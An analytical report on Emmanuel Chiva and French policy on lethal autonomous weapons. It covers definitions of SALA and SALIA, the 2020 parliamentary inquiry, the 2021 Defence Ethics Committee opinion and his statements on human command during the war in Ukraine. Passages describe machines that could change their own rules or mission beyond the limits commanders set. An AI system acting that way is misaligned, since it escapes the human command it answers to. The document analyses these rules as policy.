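# Emmanuel Chiva on lethal autonomous weapons and human control

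## Who is Emmanuel Chiva, and what was France's policy when he began to speak for it?

Emmanuel Chiva is a French specialist in artificial intelligence and military simulation. He headed France's Defence Innovation Agency (AID) from 2018 to 2022 and its arms procurement directorate (DGA) from 2022 to 2025. In both posts he spoke for French policy on lethal autonomous weapons. France rejects weapons that would choose and attack targets with full autonomy, which French officials call SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*), but permits lethal weapons with some autonomy, provided they stay under human command.

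### Career and powers

Chiva came to government from business. He completed a doctorate in biomathematics, specialising in AI, in 1996. The next year he joined MASA, a French applied-mathematics company, where he built up a military simulation division. One of its products, SCIPIO, trained the French Army's command posts, and in 2004 he co-wrote a conference paper on how software "command agents" performed in command-post training. He went on to two more simulation firms, SILKAN and its offshoot AGUERIS. According to his official biography, the Direction générale de l'armement's *Emmanuel Chiva*, he founded and managed thirteen companies in all.

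Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, chose Emmanuel Chiva to run the newly created AID from 1 September 2018. She consulted the head of the DGA, to which the new agency would report, according to SDQuebec's *Artificial intelligence expert gets top job at French defense innovation agency* (2018). The agency had money for early-stage projects and a budget of some €1.2 billion, according to the journalist Pierre Tran in *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate* (2025). Tran also writes that Chiva started the Red Team there, a group of science-fiction writers whom the agency asked to imagine future scenarios.

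President Emmanuel Macron appointed Chiva to a much larger post, head of the DGA, on 29 July 2022, on the proposal of Sébastien Lecornu, Parly's successor. The directorate had more than 10,000 staff. Its four tasks, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Nominations à la Direction Générale de l’Armement* (2022), were equipping the forces, preparing future weapon systems, steering industrial strategy and supporting arms exports. Chiva shared responsibility for the equipment budget, programme 146, with the chief of the defence staff, as the chairman of the defence committee reminded him at the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2023). Even there his independence was limited, because the DGA negotiates orders that run over several years but, as Tran explains, has to go to the finance ministry each year for the cash.

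Chiva could decide which ideas to fund and, later, negotiate the contracts for whole weapons, which his engineers certified before the forces received them. That gave him a good deal of influence over how much autonomy a French weapon had in practice. But the president and the minister, who could also replace him, decided what France would refuse to build.

The government replaced Chiva as head of the DGA in November 2025. On 22 October he had appeared before deputies to defend the 2026 budget (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2025). Within three weeks the cabinet had named Patrick Pailloux, a former intelligence officer and chief of staff to the armed forces minister, to take over on 17 November. An opposition deputy, Saintoul (2025), called it a sacking and asked for the real reasons. The government's reply, in *Changement de direction à la DGA*, praised Chiva's work but gave no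 reasons. According to press accounts that Tran gathered, Chiva had annoyed the big contractors by demanding faster production, and DGA staff with his reforms. None of these accounts mentions autonomous weapons.

Pailloux still headed the DGA in October 2026, when La Lettre's *DGA : Patrick Pailloux reprend la main sur le pilotage des risques nucléaires* (2026) reported on a contract he had cancelled, so reference pages that list Chiva as the incumbent are out of date. Chiva has run ONERA, the state aerospace research centre, since 18 March 2026, according to Dubois's *France Appoints New Onera Boss Emmanuel Chiva*. The centre has about 2,200 staff, and its work includes combat aircraft and missiles. The DGA and the AID, both of which Chiva used to lead, supervise it, according to Theatrum Belli's *ONERA : 80 années d’excellence au service de notre souveraineté militaire*.

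### Automation, autonomy and the loop

French policy depends on a distinction between automation and autonomy. An automated weapon carries out actions that somebody programmed in advance. Autonomy is harder to define, and two members of the National Assembly, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, spent much of a parliamentary inquiry trying to do so. *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020) traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "rule" and describes an autonomous system as one that could assign itself a mission.

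One of their witnesses, Gérard de Boisboissel of the Saint-Cyr military academy's research centre, offered a more practical test based on how far a commander can predict the machine's behaviour. With an automated system, the commander knows what it will do in a given situation. With a semi-autonomous one, the commander can foresee the final effect but not how the machine will reach it, while a fully autonomous system acts alone.

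A second vocabulary describes the person's part in the "loop" of decisions that ends in a shot:

- With a human **in the loop**, a person must approve each strike. Remotely piloted drones such as those that French forces flew in the Sahel work this way.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon can fire by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Phalanx, the gun that defends American warships against incoming missiles, is an example: the crew can leave it to engage automatically, and can switch it off.
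- With a human **out of the loop**, nobody has any part once the weapon is active. A landmine goes off by itself after someone has laid it.

De Ganay and Gouttefarde use the French-British SCALP cruise missile as an example of the middle case because it can divert to a preset zone and crash there if it fails to reach its target. The example is awkward because this fallback is programmed in advance and can operate without human supervision.

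The two vocabularies do not match. A landmine, for example, has no human in the loop, but it is not a SALA under the French definition because it is a simple automatic device. The deputies also exclude the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, although it can detect a target and fire without human intervention. They exclude it because it follows fixed, programmed criteria, cannot adapt to a changing environment, and does not move.

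For a finer scale they borrow six levels from Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the same Saint-Cyr centre.

| Level | What the machine does | Who or what decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows remote control | The operator |
| L1 | Copies the operator's actions | The operator; the machine fires only when the operator does |
| L2 | Finds its route and detects possible targets | A supervisor, who also chooses among the targets |
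| L3 | Moves by itself and proposes a target | A supervisor, who must authorise the shot |
| L4 | Selects its own target | The machine, though a supervisor can deactivate it |
| L5 | Selects its own target | The machine, and only its destruction can stop it |

The two deputies conclude that only L5 is a SALA, and no such weapon existed in 2020. But they define the term in different ways. Early on, they define a SALA as a weapon that can choose and engage a target in a changing environment without human intervention, and they present this definition as common ground internationally. An L4 machine can also do this if its supervisor only watches. In their draft resolution for the Assembly, they use a definition that far fewer weapons would meet: a system that can set or change its own objectives without human validation and is subject to no supervision or chain of command.

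De Ganay and Gouttefarde also misdescribe their opponents when they say that the campaigners want the term to cover every lethal robot whatever its autonomy, including remotely piloted drones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that, once active, can choose and attack a target without human control, and adds that nobody has yet developed one. This is close to the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, which *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War* quotes: a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It is also close to the deputies' own first definition, and their real disagreement with the campaigners was over L4.

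### What France had ruled out by 2020

Macron and his government came out publicly against killer robots in the spring of 2018. A deputy gave that date in a written question on the Assemblée nationale website, and complained that France was proposing only a non-binding political declaration abroad. The minister, Parly, promised that Terminator would not parade on the Champs-Élysées in a speech at Saclay on 5 April 2019, which the ministry issued as *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (2019).

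Parly (2019) set out the policy more carefully that December in an opinion piece for the American magazine *Defense News*. She credited Macron with the position that no fully autonomous machine beyond "any form of human control" may decide who lives and who dies. She wrote that France would not deploy such a weapon and that an army that respects international law had no operational interest in one. The refusal is firm, but it applies only to weapons that are both fully autonomous and beyond any human control. A weapon that selects its own targets while an officer can switch it off does not clearly meet either condition.

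The ministry's AI strategy, published in September 2019, describes what France wanted instead of such machines. De Ganay and Gouttefarde list three principles from it: respect for international law, enough human control over every weapon system, and the permanent responsibility of human command. The third, which recurs throughout French statements on the subject, means that only a human commander may define and validate the rules by which a weapon operates and engages. The strategy had about €700 million in funding over the life of the military spending plan, and the unit that coordinated defence AI was part of Chiva's agency.

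Abroad, France preferred regulation to a ban. In 2013 it had started the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. It considered the eleven guiding principles that states adopted there in 2019 a diplomatic success. When the European Parliament called for a binding prohibition in 2018, France did not support it. De Ganay and Gouttefarde agreed with the government. They thought a ban on weapons that did not exist would be futile and might cut off funds for research on robotics that had other uses. They also doubted that the United States, Russia or China would join a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

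The two deputies had begun work in November 2019, held about thirty hearings, and visited Brussels and Washington. Their report, which the defence committee voted unanimously to publish on 22 July 2020, contains the fullest statement of Parly's one-sentence claim that a fully autonomous weapon is of no operational interest to the forces.

The argument starts with what armies want AI to do: keep soldiers away from danger, take over tedious work and help commanders decide faster. In each case, a person still makes the decision. One example is the OPTIO X20, a robot that the French manufacturer Nexter showed in 2018. It carries a 20 mm cannon and should drive itself, but a human takes over when it detects something.

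The chain of command also requires that a commander be able to retake control of a weapon at any moment, to give it new orders, cancel old ones or change the rules of engagement. A commander could do none of this with a machine that set its own objectives. He or she could not weigh the threat against the terrain and the wider tactical situation, but would still be answerable for the shot. Berthier told the inquiry that no military leader would accept a machine without control over its objectives. The deputies sum this up as "neither Rambo nor Terminator", meaning that an army has no use for a soldier or a robot that ignores orders.

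They see two exceptions. Terrorists might use such a weapon, and a retreating army might leave some behind, like a minefield, to slow its enemy. They think both uses would be illegal.

This is a persuasive argument against L5, but it depends heavily on defining a SALA as a weapon that has escaped its commander, which commanders would obviously not want. The evidence about other countries is weaker. The witnesses the deputies quote on this point are French, and some are officials of the armed forces ministry. Elsewhere in the report, the deputies note that in 2017 the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov announced combat drones that would make their own decisions, including the decision to engage.

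The lower levels of autonomy pose a larger difficulty. De Ganay and Gouttefarde say that a commander could delegate part of a mission to a machine, but never the decision to fire. They then quote de Boisboissel's prediction that lethal systems with supervised autonomy over that decision will "inevitably" appear in the coming decades, because they react faster than people, do not tire and can cope with attacks that would overwhelm a human crew. The deputies expect autonomy to spread fastest in the air and under water, where links to an operator can fail. They concede that the important question is the use of "relatively autonomous" weapons, which could bring strategic superiority, so operational interest is here an argument for autonomy rather than against it.

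Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing member of the inquiry, made a related objection in an annex. He saw a contradiction in calling for limits on SALA while promoting military AI for fear of falling behind. He wanted precise cases that states would recognise as red lines.

The deputies heard Chiva as director of the AID, together with Michaël Krajecki, who ran its AI project. They cite Chiva twice, on French competence in AI and on the drones that are to escort Europe's future combat aircraft. These drones would be able to reassign targets with the pilot's authorisation. Neither passage deals with a weapon that fires first and leaves a human to intervene. By then Parly had referred autonomous weapons to a new advisory body, the Defence Ethics Committee, whose opinion of 29 April 2021 named the permitted kind of weapon SALIA.

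## What does the 2021 ethics opinion forbid, and what does it permit?

The Defence Ethics Committee advised France never to use, make or export a SALA, and to accept SALIA on conditions. The difference is whether the weapon can change its own rules of operation beyond the limits a commander has set. A weapon that finds and attacks targets without anyone approving the shot can therefore be a SALIA, provided it stays within those limits.

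### The committee and its powers

Parly (2020) made the request in *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, her speech of 10 January launching the committee. She expected armies worldwide to develop autonomous weapons, and she wanted a considered answer to critics of military AI in Europe and beyond. She asked for first views by the summer and told the members she expected them to speak freely. But she also repeated that France would never use fully autonomous weapons, so the committee was examining a policy she already treated as settled.

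Bernard Pêcheur, a retired section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chaired the eighteen-member committee. His deputy was General Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff. The others included a historian, a neurologist, the president of a bank, several officers, an ethics adviser from the DGA and an engineer from ONERA, the research centre that Chiva now runs. The membership list includes nobody from the groups that campaigned for a ban.

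The committee can only advise. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), it makes proposals and recommendations to the minister, who appoints its members and decides whether to publish their work. It may not deal with the conduct of current operations. The head of the DGA, a post Chiva took up in 2022, proposes two of the members and can refer questions to the committee.

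### What makes a weapon a SALA

The official English version, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), defines a SALA in paragraph 10 and again, in slightly different words, in paragraph 52. The definition has four elements, and a weapon must meet all of them:

- It is a lethal weapon system. This includes a cyber weapon that can kill, for instance by attacking a hospital, but not software that only advises a human. The committee also leaves remotely piloted drones aside.
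- Its makers have programmed it to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly the rules for engaging targets.
- The change can take it beyond the framework of use that its commanders fixed at the start.
- It can compute a decision and act on it without a human commander having assessed the situation.

The word "programmed" matters because the committee denies that any machine is autonomous in the philosophical sense of giving itself its own laws. People write the rules in its software, including any rule that allows the machine to disregard the others. A SALA is therefore a machine whose designers have allowed it to exceed its limits, rather than one that has acquired a will, so a procurement agency can refuse to order it.

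The "framework of use" means the limits that the command sets for each mission: the target, the area, the time, other constraints and the rules of engagement. "Assessment of the situation" is a technical term for the reasoning by which a commander weighs everything that affects the military situation and decides what to do.

Paragraph 10 of the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) defines a SALA more broadly in the English version than in the French original. In the English, a SALA can change its rules and is therefore likely to depart from its framework. In the French, the change itself has to go beyond the framework. Suppose that, during a mission, a weapon adjusts how it recognises a tank but keeps to its assigned area, period and type of target. It could be a SALA under the English definition but not under the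 French one. Paragraph 52 uses the narrower sense in both languages, so that is the safer reading.

Even so, this definition covers somewhat more than the earlier French ones. At the CCW talks in August 2019, France described a weapon that alters its own mission and uses force without any human control or oversight. The armed forces' joint doctrine centre described a machine that nobody could deactivate. The Defence Ethics Committee remarks that both describe an extreme case, and its own definition does not require that the weapon be impossible to stop. A machine that could rewrite its mission but that an officer could still switch off would be a SALA under the committee's definition, but it would not reach L5, the only level that the deputies counted as a SALA in 2020.

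### What makes a weapon a SALIA

A SALIA is a lethal weapon to which commanders can delegate critical tasks, after assessing the situation and under their own responsibility. The Defence Ethics Committee gives identification, classification, interception and engagement as examples of these tasks. The delegation must be limited in time and space and subject to conditions. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or design features that prevent failures and misuse and stop the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and report.

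The official English version calls these weapons "partially autonomous lethal weapon systems" (PALWS), but the French name means "lethal weapon systems integrating autonomy". The English term makes a SALIA sound merely less autonomous than a SALA, although the committee insists that they differ in kind because of the role humans play in certain critical functions.

Paragraph 12 adds that a SALIA cannot take lethal initiatives that would alter its field of operation, but the paragraph does not forbid the weapon to open fire by itself within that field. Summaries sometimes overstate this restriction. The trade publication ActuIA, for example, reported that a SALIA could not take lethal initiatives without human control and that humans remain central to decisions to use lethal force.

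The committee's main example of a weapon that fires by itself is Phalanx, the American ship-defence gun, which it mentions when discussing who would be responsible if a SALIA destroyed a friendly or neutral aircraft. The committee would ask who chose to use the system there, whether they knew it could make such an error, and whether its designers had documented the risk. It does not suggest that France should reject such weapons.

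The committee does not count a naval mine as a SALIA, because the mine has one main sensor and one main reaction. The deputies had similarly not counted a landmine as a SALA.

The Defence Ethics Committee leaves open whether a machine may open fire without a human. It accepts as fair the question of whether targeting and firing are special functions that a SALIA should not have, and answers that a risk analysis should decide, without ruling out any technology in advance. The same question appears in an appendix that lists questions for the lawyers who review new weapons. The committee's position is more permissive than that of the 2020 parliamentary report, which said that a commander could never delegate the decision to fire.

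Two other passages make the boundary with SALA less clear. The committee cannot rule out that, in exceptional circumstances, a weapon might exceed its specifications and gain an advantage by doing so, and that commanders might find this acceptable. It concludes that the line between the two categories must depend on safeguards built into the weapon and the organisation, as well as on the good conduct of the weapon's users. It also accepts that a SALIA may contain machine-learning software able to change its own rules, or those of another SALIA, during a mission. This is consistent with the definition of a SALA only if every such change stays within the commander's framework. The boundary therefore depends largely on how broadly the commander sets that framework, and the committee sets no maximum area, duration or range of targets.

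### Four reasons for renouncing SALA

The Defence Ethics Committee calls the government's decision to renounce SALA "unquestionably sound" and gives four reasons, which rest on quite different assumptions.

The committee objects that a SALA would break the chain of command, as the deputies had already argued in 2020. This objection holds only if a commander cannot authorise a departure from the framework in advance. A supporter of such weapons could reply that, by the committee's own account, people write the rule that lets the machine disregard its other rules. The committee would presumably answer that a commander who gives such permission does not know what he or she is ordering.

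The constitutional reason is specific to France. The committee derives from four articles of the Constitution a principle that the English version calls "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces". Under this principle, the president and the government must be free to direct armed force, and military leaders answer to them for its use. A weapon that set its own mission would remove part of that force from their control. The argument assumes that a principle about who directs the armed forces also governs how a machine works. That is plausible, but an argument based on the French Constitution gives other countries no reason to agree.

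The committee makes a more modest claim about humanitarian law, which is that SALA would give no assurance of compliance, not that they would necessarily break the law. Its example is a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. What the soldier should do depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signs in the surroundings, and even soldiers do not always resolve such cases the same way. The argument assumes that programmers cannot reproduce that judgement, so better technology could weaken it. The example is also a problem for any SALIA that identifies and engages people, unless its commander has confined it to places where such a case will not arise.

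The last reason is military ethics, by which the committee means honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. It fears that letting a machine decide to open fire could cause an identity crisis in the forces, or even destroy their cohesion. Here the committee is predicting how soldiers would feel, and assuming that their honour depends on making certain decisions themselves. But it also says that handing some functions to a SALIA is not in itself contrary to honour or dignity, so it must believe that delegation is dishonourable only when it has no limits.

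The committee opposed manufacturing and exporting these weapons, as well as using them. It also thought French citizens might stop supporting operations that used them.

### The conditions on SALIA

The Defence Ethics Committee's arguments for allowing SALIA are largely those the deputies had heard in 2020, about speed, numbers and endurance. The committee adds the examples of missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and swarms of small armed drones that could overwhelm a base. One of its members explained in War on the Rocks that the committee had concluded such weapons "could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions". Most of the opinion's 25 recommendations set out those conditions.

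**In use**, a SALIA must never operate without a framework or be able to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it. Even in an emergency, commanders must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework. One SALIA may not give another a mission that exceeds the original framework unless commanders approve it, a rule that would matter most in a swarm. The Defence Ethics Committee prefers machine learning to take place between missions, when people can check the data and the resulting changes. It does not forbid learning during a mission, but asks the ministry to specify when it is allowed.

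In design, engineers must study the risks from the moment the forces state a requirement, and must do the same for products bought off the shelf. They must test and qualify every critical function that involves autonomous decisions. The ministry must record who is responsible for what, from the first definition of the weapon to its use, and France should keep national control over the critical technology. The DGA does much of this work.

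The designers must also provide means for people to keep control. The committee suggests several options: a constant link to the command, tracking, a device to abort a manoeuvre, self-destruction if the link fails, and orders confirmed by two different methods. An emergency off switch is required only "if necessary", and the committee describes human control as supervision of a weapon's high-level goals rather than of each combat action. Under the doctrine centre's definition, reproduced in an appendix, a semi-autonomous weapon that unexpectedly loses contact keeps strictly to its last instructions and may finish its mission before it returns or waits for the link to come back.

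**Training** has to reach everyone from operators to strategic leaders, and the committee wants engineers, diplomats and politicians to learn about the risks too. It worries that soldiers will trust the machine blindly, stop paying attention, or lose confidence in their ability to take over, so it says designers must not treat the human as a last resort for situations the automation cannot handle. This is one of the opinion's most useful warnings, because a supervisor who has done nothing for hours may have only seconds to understand what has gone wrong.

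Review begins with the legal examination that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for any new weapon. The committee wants a complete examination whenever France develops autonomous decision-making in a lethal weapon, especially for identification, classification and opening fire. Lawyers would ask, for example, how late commanders can cancel an attack and what the weapon does when there is doubt about a target. Later changes to the weapon's functions may require a new examination. After each lethal action, the command must evaluate the consequences, and the forces must pass on what they learn to technical and legal authorities.

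### Research, and the ministry's response

The committee did not want the refusal of SALA to stop research on autonomy. It feared that France would fall behind scientifically, and it wanted French forces to be able to counter SALA built by others. According to SD Québec's *De nouvelles règles éthiques pour encadrer les armes autonomes* (2021), Pêcheur expected states to field autonomous systems and terrorist groups to try. The English version of the opinion calls an attack with such systems on French troops or civilians "likely", but the committee's French text says only that it is "pas improbable" (not improbable).

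French researchers could therefore study how to neutralise an enemy's SALA, but the forces could not use SALA to do it. The Defence Ethics Committee saw a risk that this research might gradually lead to weapons that escape human control, so it asked for ethical rules and compliance checks. It did not say when building an experimental system would count as the kind of manufacture it wanted France to refuse. This matters in practice because a team developing a defence against SALA may want something realistic to test it on.

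The ministry welcomed the opinion but did not immediately accept all of it. According to ActuIA, it said that it would study the text before giving its views on the use of these systems, and that Parly would comment once her departments had absorbed the conclusions. It did condemn the development, use and export of fully autonomous weapons straight away, and it followed the committee's test in defining them as weapons able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set. It reserved its position on the conditions for what France would allow.

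The Defence Ethics Committee had asked for regular updates to its opinion. Parly had already asked the committee in January 2021 for advice on the digital environment of combatants, which it treated as a continuation of its work on autonomous weapons. A later ministerial request, on AI in defence generally, led to the committee's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025).

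## What has Chiva said about human command, and did the war in Ukraine change it?

Chiva's clearest statement on human command dates from November 2024 and is quoted in *Defence AI* (2024), an article on the Ministère des Armées' website. He said AI "does not have the right to define or modify the mission" that people have given it, and called this rule "the permanence of command responsibility". The rule is older than Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war changed which drones he wanted and how soon he wanted them, but in three wartime hearings before deputies he never cited the war to argue for a looser or stricter rule.

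### Before the invasion

In 2019, while running the AID, Chiva published an article in the *Revue Défense Nationale* on AI as an engine of French defence innovation. A deputy, Lysiane Métayer, summarised it to him at the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva* (2023). By her account, he had described AI as one of the guarantees of France's strategic autonomy, its ability to act without depending on other countries. To avoid falling behind, she said, he wanted France to concentrate its resources on newer problems: AI that needs little data or computing power, AI whose results people can explain, and the weak points of AI systems. He also wanted a national recruitment effort.

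Explainability matters to command because an officer can hardly answer for a target if nobody can reconstruct why a machine proposed it. But Métayer had only one minute to ask her question, which was whether France had become sovereign in AI, so her summary is a poor guide to anything the article may say about weapons.

Chiva also gave interviews around the time of the AID's innovation fair. In L'Usine Nouvelle's *Nous visons les entreprises qui ont un potentiel dual* (2020), he argued that the ministry had to spot technologies that could reach the battlefield sooner, so that it could counter them and assess their military uses. La Tribune's *Notre objectif est de garder les startups en France* (2021) reviewed the agency's first three years with him, just before a fair that featured more than 110 projects.

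The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 cited Chiva on the drones that are to escort Europe's future combat aircraft. The drones would reassign targets with the pilot's authorisation, which would keep a human in the loop at least for a change of target.

The official policy he worked under is a firmer baseline than these scattered remarks. In September 2019, the ministry's AI strategy already included the permanent responsibility of human command as a principle, so he was using familiar language when he spoke of the "permanence of command responsibility" five years later.

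### Why the war made autonomy more useful

An operator usually flies a small attack drone by radio, watching the pictures it sends back and sending it steering commands. An enemy can cut this link by flooding its frequencies with noise, and a drone that depends entirely on the operator will then probably miss or crash.

Engineers have several ways around radio jamming. The Sénat summary of *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), a report by three senators on how drone warfare has developed, lists wired links, satellite links and growing AI-based autonomy as additions to ordinary radio control. A cable is immune to radio jamming but limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. A satellite link reaches further but leaves an army dependent on whoever owns the satellites. Chiva made this point to deputies at a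 hearing in June 2025, reminding them what had happened when Ukraine's forces lost Starlink, the American satellite internet service (Theatrum Belli, *Audition d’Emmanuel Chiva, délégué général de l’armement*, 2025). Software on board the drone needs no link at all, and it is the only one of the three solutions that can take the operator out of the final approach.

The ministry's 2024 article describes some Ukrainian drones as able to get past Russian jamming and, if necessary, continue their mission without the operator. It does not explain whether these drones choose their own targets. This is a serious gap, because a drone that keeps flying towards a tank a person has already marked is very different from one that searches for another tank.

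Like jamming, the number of drones needed in Ukraine is a reason to make them more autonomous. According to the Ministère des Armées, some Ukrainian authorities speak of needing 100,000 to 120,000 drones a month, and the British think-tank RUSI estimates that Ukraine loses nearly 10,000 a month. The ministry's article doesn't date either figure or explain the gap between them. Even the lower figure is more than 300 drones a day. At that rate, drones have to be cheap, and finding a trained operator for each flight becomes hard. Autonomy would help if it let one person supervise several drones at once.

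The pace at which drone software changes in Ukraine is harder to reconcile with French policy. Software at the front lasts less than twelve weeks before the enemy identifies it and may exploit a flaw. Commander Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, admires how Ukrainian programmers tinker in garages and test new approaches quickly. But the ethics committee's conditions include technical tests of critical autonomous functions and, after some changes, a new legal examination. An army that replaces its software four or five times a year would have to complete these tests and examinations very quickly or do fewer of them.

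Chiva was already concerned about jamming before the war in Ukraine. The Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2020*, for which he wrote the editorial, lists a call for projects to protect satellite-navigation antennas against it. That work concerned a vehicle's ability to determine its position, rather than its link to an operator, but a drone at the front can lose both.

### The hearings of 2022 and 2023

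Chiva took over the DGA five months after the invasion of Ukraine. He first appeared before the defence committee in that post on 11 October 2022, in a closed session. The Assemblée nationale later published the minutes as *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Emmanuel Chiva* (2022). A deputy asked whether France should invest in cheap equipment it could afford to lose in large numbers. Chiva would not say how much of the next military budget should go to such equipment, but he described two calls for projects, COLIBRI and LARINAE, for weapons that could neutralise a threat at 5 and 50 kilometres respectively.

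The calls were for loitering munitions, small flying weapons that can wait over an area before they strike. Chiva wanted them to be cheap, effective, quick to deliver and easy for soldiers to learn. He also wanted *autonomie*, which here means how long the weapon can stay over its area, not whether it can make decisions. In his hearings, "autonomy" often refers to flying time or French sovereignty.

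He told the deputies that the DGA had described the effect it wanted and left the design to industry, without specifying whether it should be a drone, a swarm or something disposable. This is a sensible way to get new ideas, but it also means companies make the first proposal about how much a munition does by itself. Chiva mentioned no limit on that, and he said nothing about human control at the hearing. But he insisted that manufacturers could not qualify weapons for the forces without the DGA, which gives the state a chance to reject a design later.

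Around the turn of the year, he gave an interview that Opexnews published as *Si nous ratons un virage technologique, il sera difficile de le rattraper*. He said the ministry should take risks on all technologies. He wanted simpler and more standardised weapons, as long as this did not compromise safety. Asked which innovation would decide technological superiority on the battlefield, he chose quantum technology, including sensors and secure communications. He did not discuss human control there either.

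Chiva raised the subject himself on 2 May 2023, at a session where he defended the military spending plan for 2024 to 2030. The plan allocated €5 billion to drones, twice the previous amount, and set a target of 250 to 300 ground robots. The war came up throughout the session. One deputy asked whether it made sense to fire a €350,000 missile at a €3,000 drone, and Chiva replied that the DGA was comparing guns, missiles and directed-energy weapons for use against drones.

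Later in the session, Métayer asked Chiva about his 2019 article. Chiva answered that AI had become a real break with the past because it now worked, and that it would be in every military system, from logistics and maintenance to weapons. He then said that the ethics committee had studied lethal autonomous weapons and had set limits "auxquelles nous nous conformons scrupuleusement" (with which we scrupulously comply), before moving on to a data-processing programme.

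The remark goes further than the ministry did in 2021, when it condemned fully autonomous weapons (SALA) and reserved its position on the conditions for SALIA, the permitted kind. Two years later Chiva, the head of procurement, said his side already obeyed the committee's limits. He did not say which limits he meant. He may have meant only the refusal of SALA, which gives up little if nobody wants such a weapon, or he may have meant the long list of conditions on testing, training and supervision, which would affect almost every programme he ran.

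Asked about combat drones at the same hearing, Chiva described work on how an uncrewed aircraft would interact with a piloted one and with its pilot. He said other projects were classified. The hearing ended behind closed doors, and the Assemblée nationale minutes do not cover that part.

### The statement of November 2024

Chiva's rule appears in the ministry's article in a passage on two large French programmes, Scorpion for the army and the future air combat system. Kévin Savornin, who wrote the article, says that drones in both will have great autonomy, "even if engagement remains the prerogative of humans". The quotation from Chiva comes immediately afterwards, but the words about engagement are Savornin's and make a stronger commitment to human control than Chiva's do.

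Chiva's rule concerns whether a weapon defines or modifies its own mission. If an officer orders a munition to destroy armoured vehicles in one valley during the next hour, and the munition picks a vehicle and strikes it, it has done neither. But no person has approved that particular strike, which a human in the loop would have had to do. The rule allows such approval, and France may require it for particular weapons, but Chiva did not say that France must do so.

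In *Deus ex machina*, a study for the French institute Ifri, De Rochegonde (2022) calls a weapon with a human in or on the loop "heteronomous", meaning that its rules come from outside it, and keeps the word "autonomous" for weapons with a human entirely out of the loop. She also explains that French doctrine grades each function of a weapon separately, including navigation, observation, aiming and the decision to fire. Chiva's rule ensures that the mission comes from outside the machine, but it does not settle how far France may automate the decision to fire.

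Chiva's wording is stricter than the 2021 opinion's in one respect. The committee objected to a machine that could change its rules of operation and so leave the framework its commanders had set, but it accepted some changes within that framework. Taken literally, Chiva ruled out any change to the mission, and he was speaking of AI in general, not only lethal weapons.

In another respect, Chiva may have been more permissive than the Comité d'éthique de la défense, depending on what he meant by "mission". The committee's framework includes the target, the area, the time and the rules of engagement. If "mission" means all of these, he was restating the committee's opinion in plainer words. If it means only the objective, a weapon that kept hunting tanks but extended its own search area would comply with his rule and break the committee's, which explicitly denies a SALIA any lethal initiative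 that would change its field of operation. Chiva probably meant the broader sense, since he had said in 2023 that he followed the committee, but two sentences in a magazine-style article are too little evidence to be sure.

A machine has neither rights nor duties, so a rule about what AI has the "right" to do applies in practice to people. Engineers must not give a weapon a function that lets it set or change its mission, and commanders must not order it to do so. As head of the DGA, Chiva could enforce the requirement on engineers.

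The article adds to the confusion by expanding SALIA, the term for weapons that France permits, as "lethal autonomous weapon systems". That is the meaning of SALA, the term for weapons that France has renounced.

The article also quotes Chiva on what the war in Ukraine taught about disinformation. He called AI a weapon of influence and said France needed the means to detect and thwart it. He drew no lesson in the article about who should control a drone.

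### A change of emphasis

The war had changed Chiva's priorities by 25 June 2025, when he returned to the defence committee for a mid-year review. He said the ministry had first planned its drones for a "permissive" setting, where the enemy could do little to stop them. It now expected to lose a great many, so it had to reconsider what they cost to buy, own and maintain.

One result was a competition for cheap long-endurance drones. The DGA had signed agreements with five companies, ranging from the aircraft maker Daher to much smaller firms, and expected first flights in 2026. Chiva was also looking to car makers and other civilian manufacturers that could mass-produce cheaply. He suggested that the successor to France's rocket launchers might be a launcher for drones or loitering munitions.

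Chiva's most relevant remark was about the "drone pact", an arrangement between the ministry and industry. The DGA would concentrate on essential military functions, such as resistance to jamming and the warhead, and keep the airframe and piloting system as simple and interchangeable as possible. The need to resist jamming creates demand for onboard autonomy, but manufacturers can also use better antennas, other frequencies or a cable, and Chiva did not say which he preferred. His wish for a simple piloting system suggests that he was not thinking mainly of sophisticated machines that choose their own targets.

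In the text that Theatrum Belli reproduces, Chiva said nothing that day about human control of lethal weapons. He could have raised the subject when Frank Giletti, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, called Ukraine a training ground for the use of AI. But Giletti asked why the ministry needed so many agencies for innovation, and Chiva answered by explaining what each one did.

Chiva's change of job is a simpler explanation for his new emphasis on attrition and delivery times, though these concerns could also have displaced the ethics of autonomy in his thinking. At the AID he promoted research, while at the DGA he had to account for late orders, unpaid bills and factory output to deputies who asked about little else. Because he changed posts within months of the invasion, it is hard to tell how much of the new emphasis came from the war and how much from the job.

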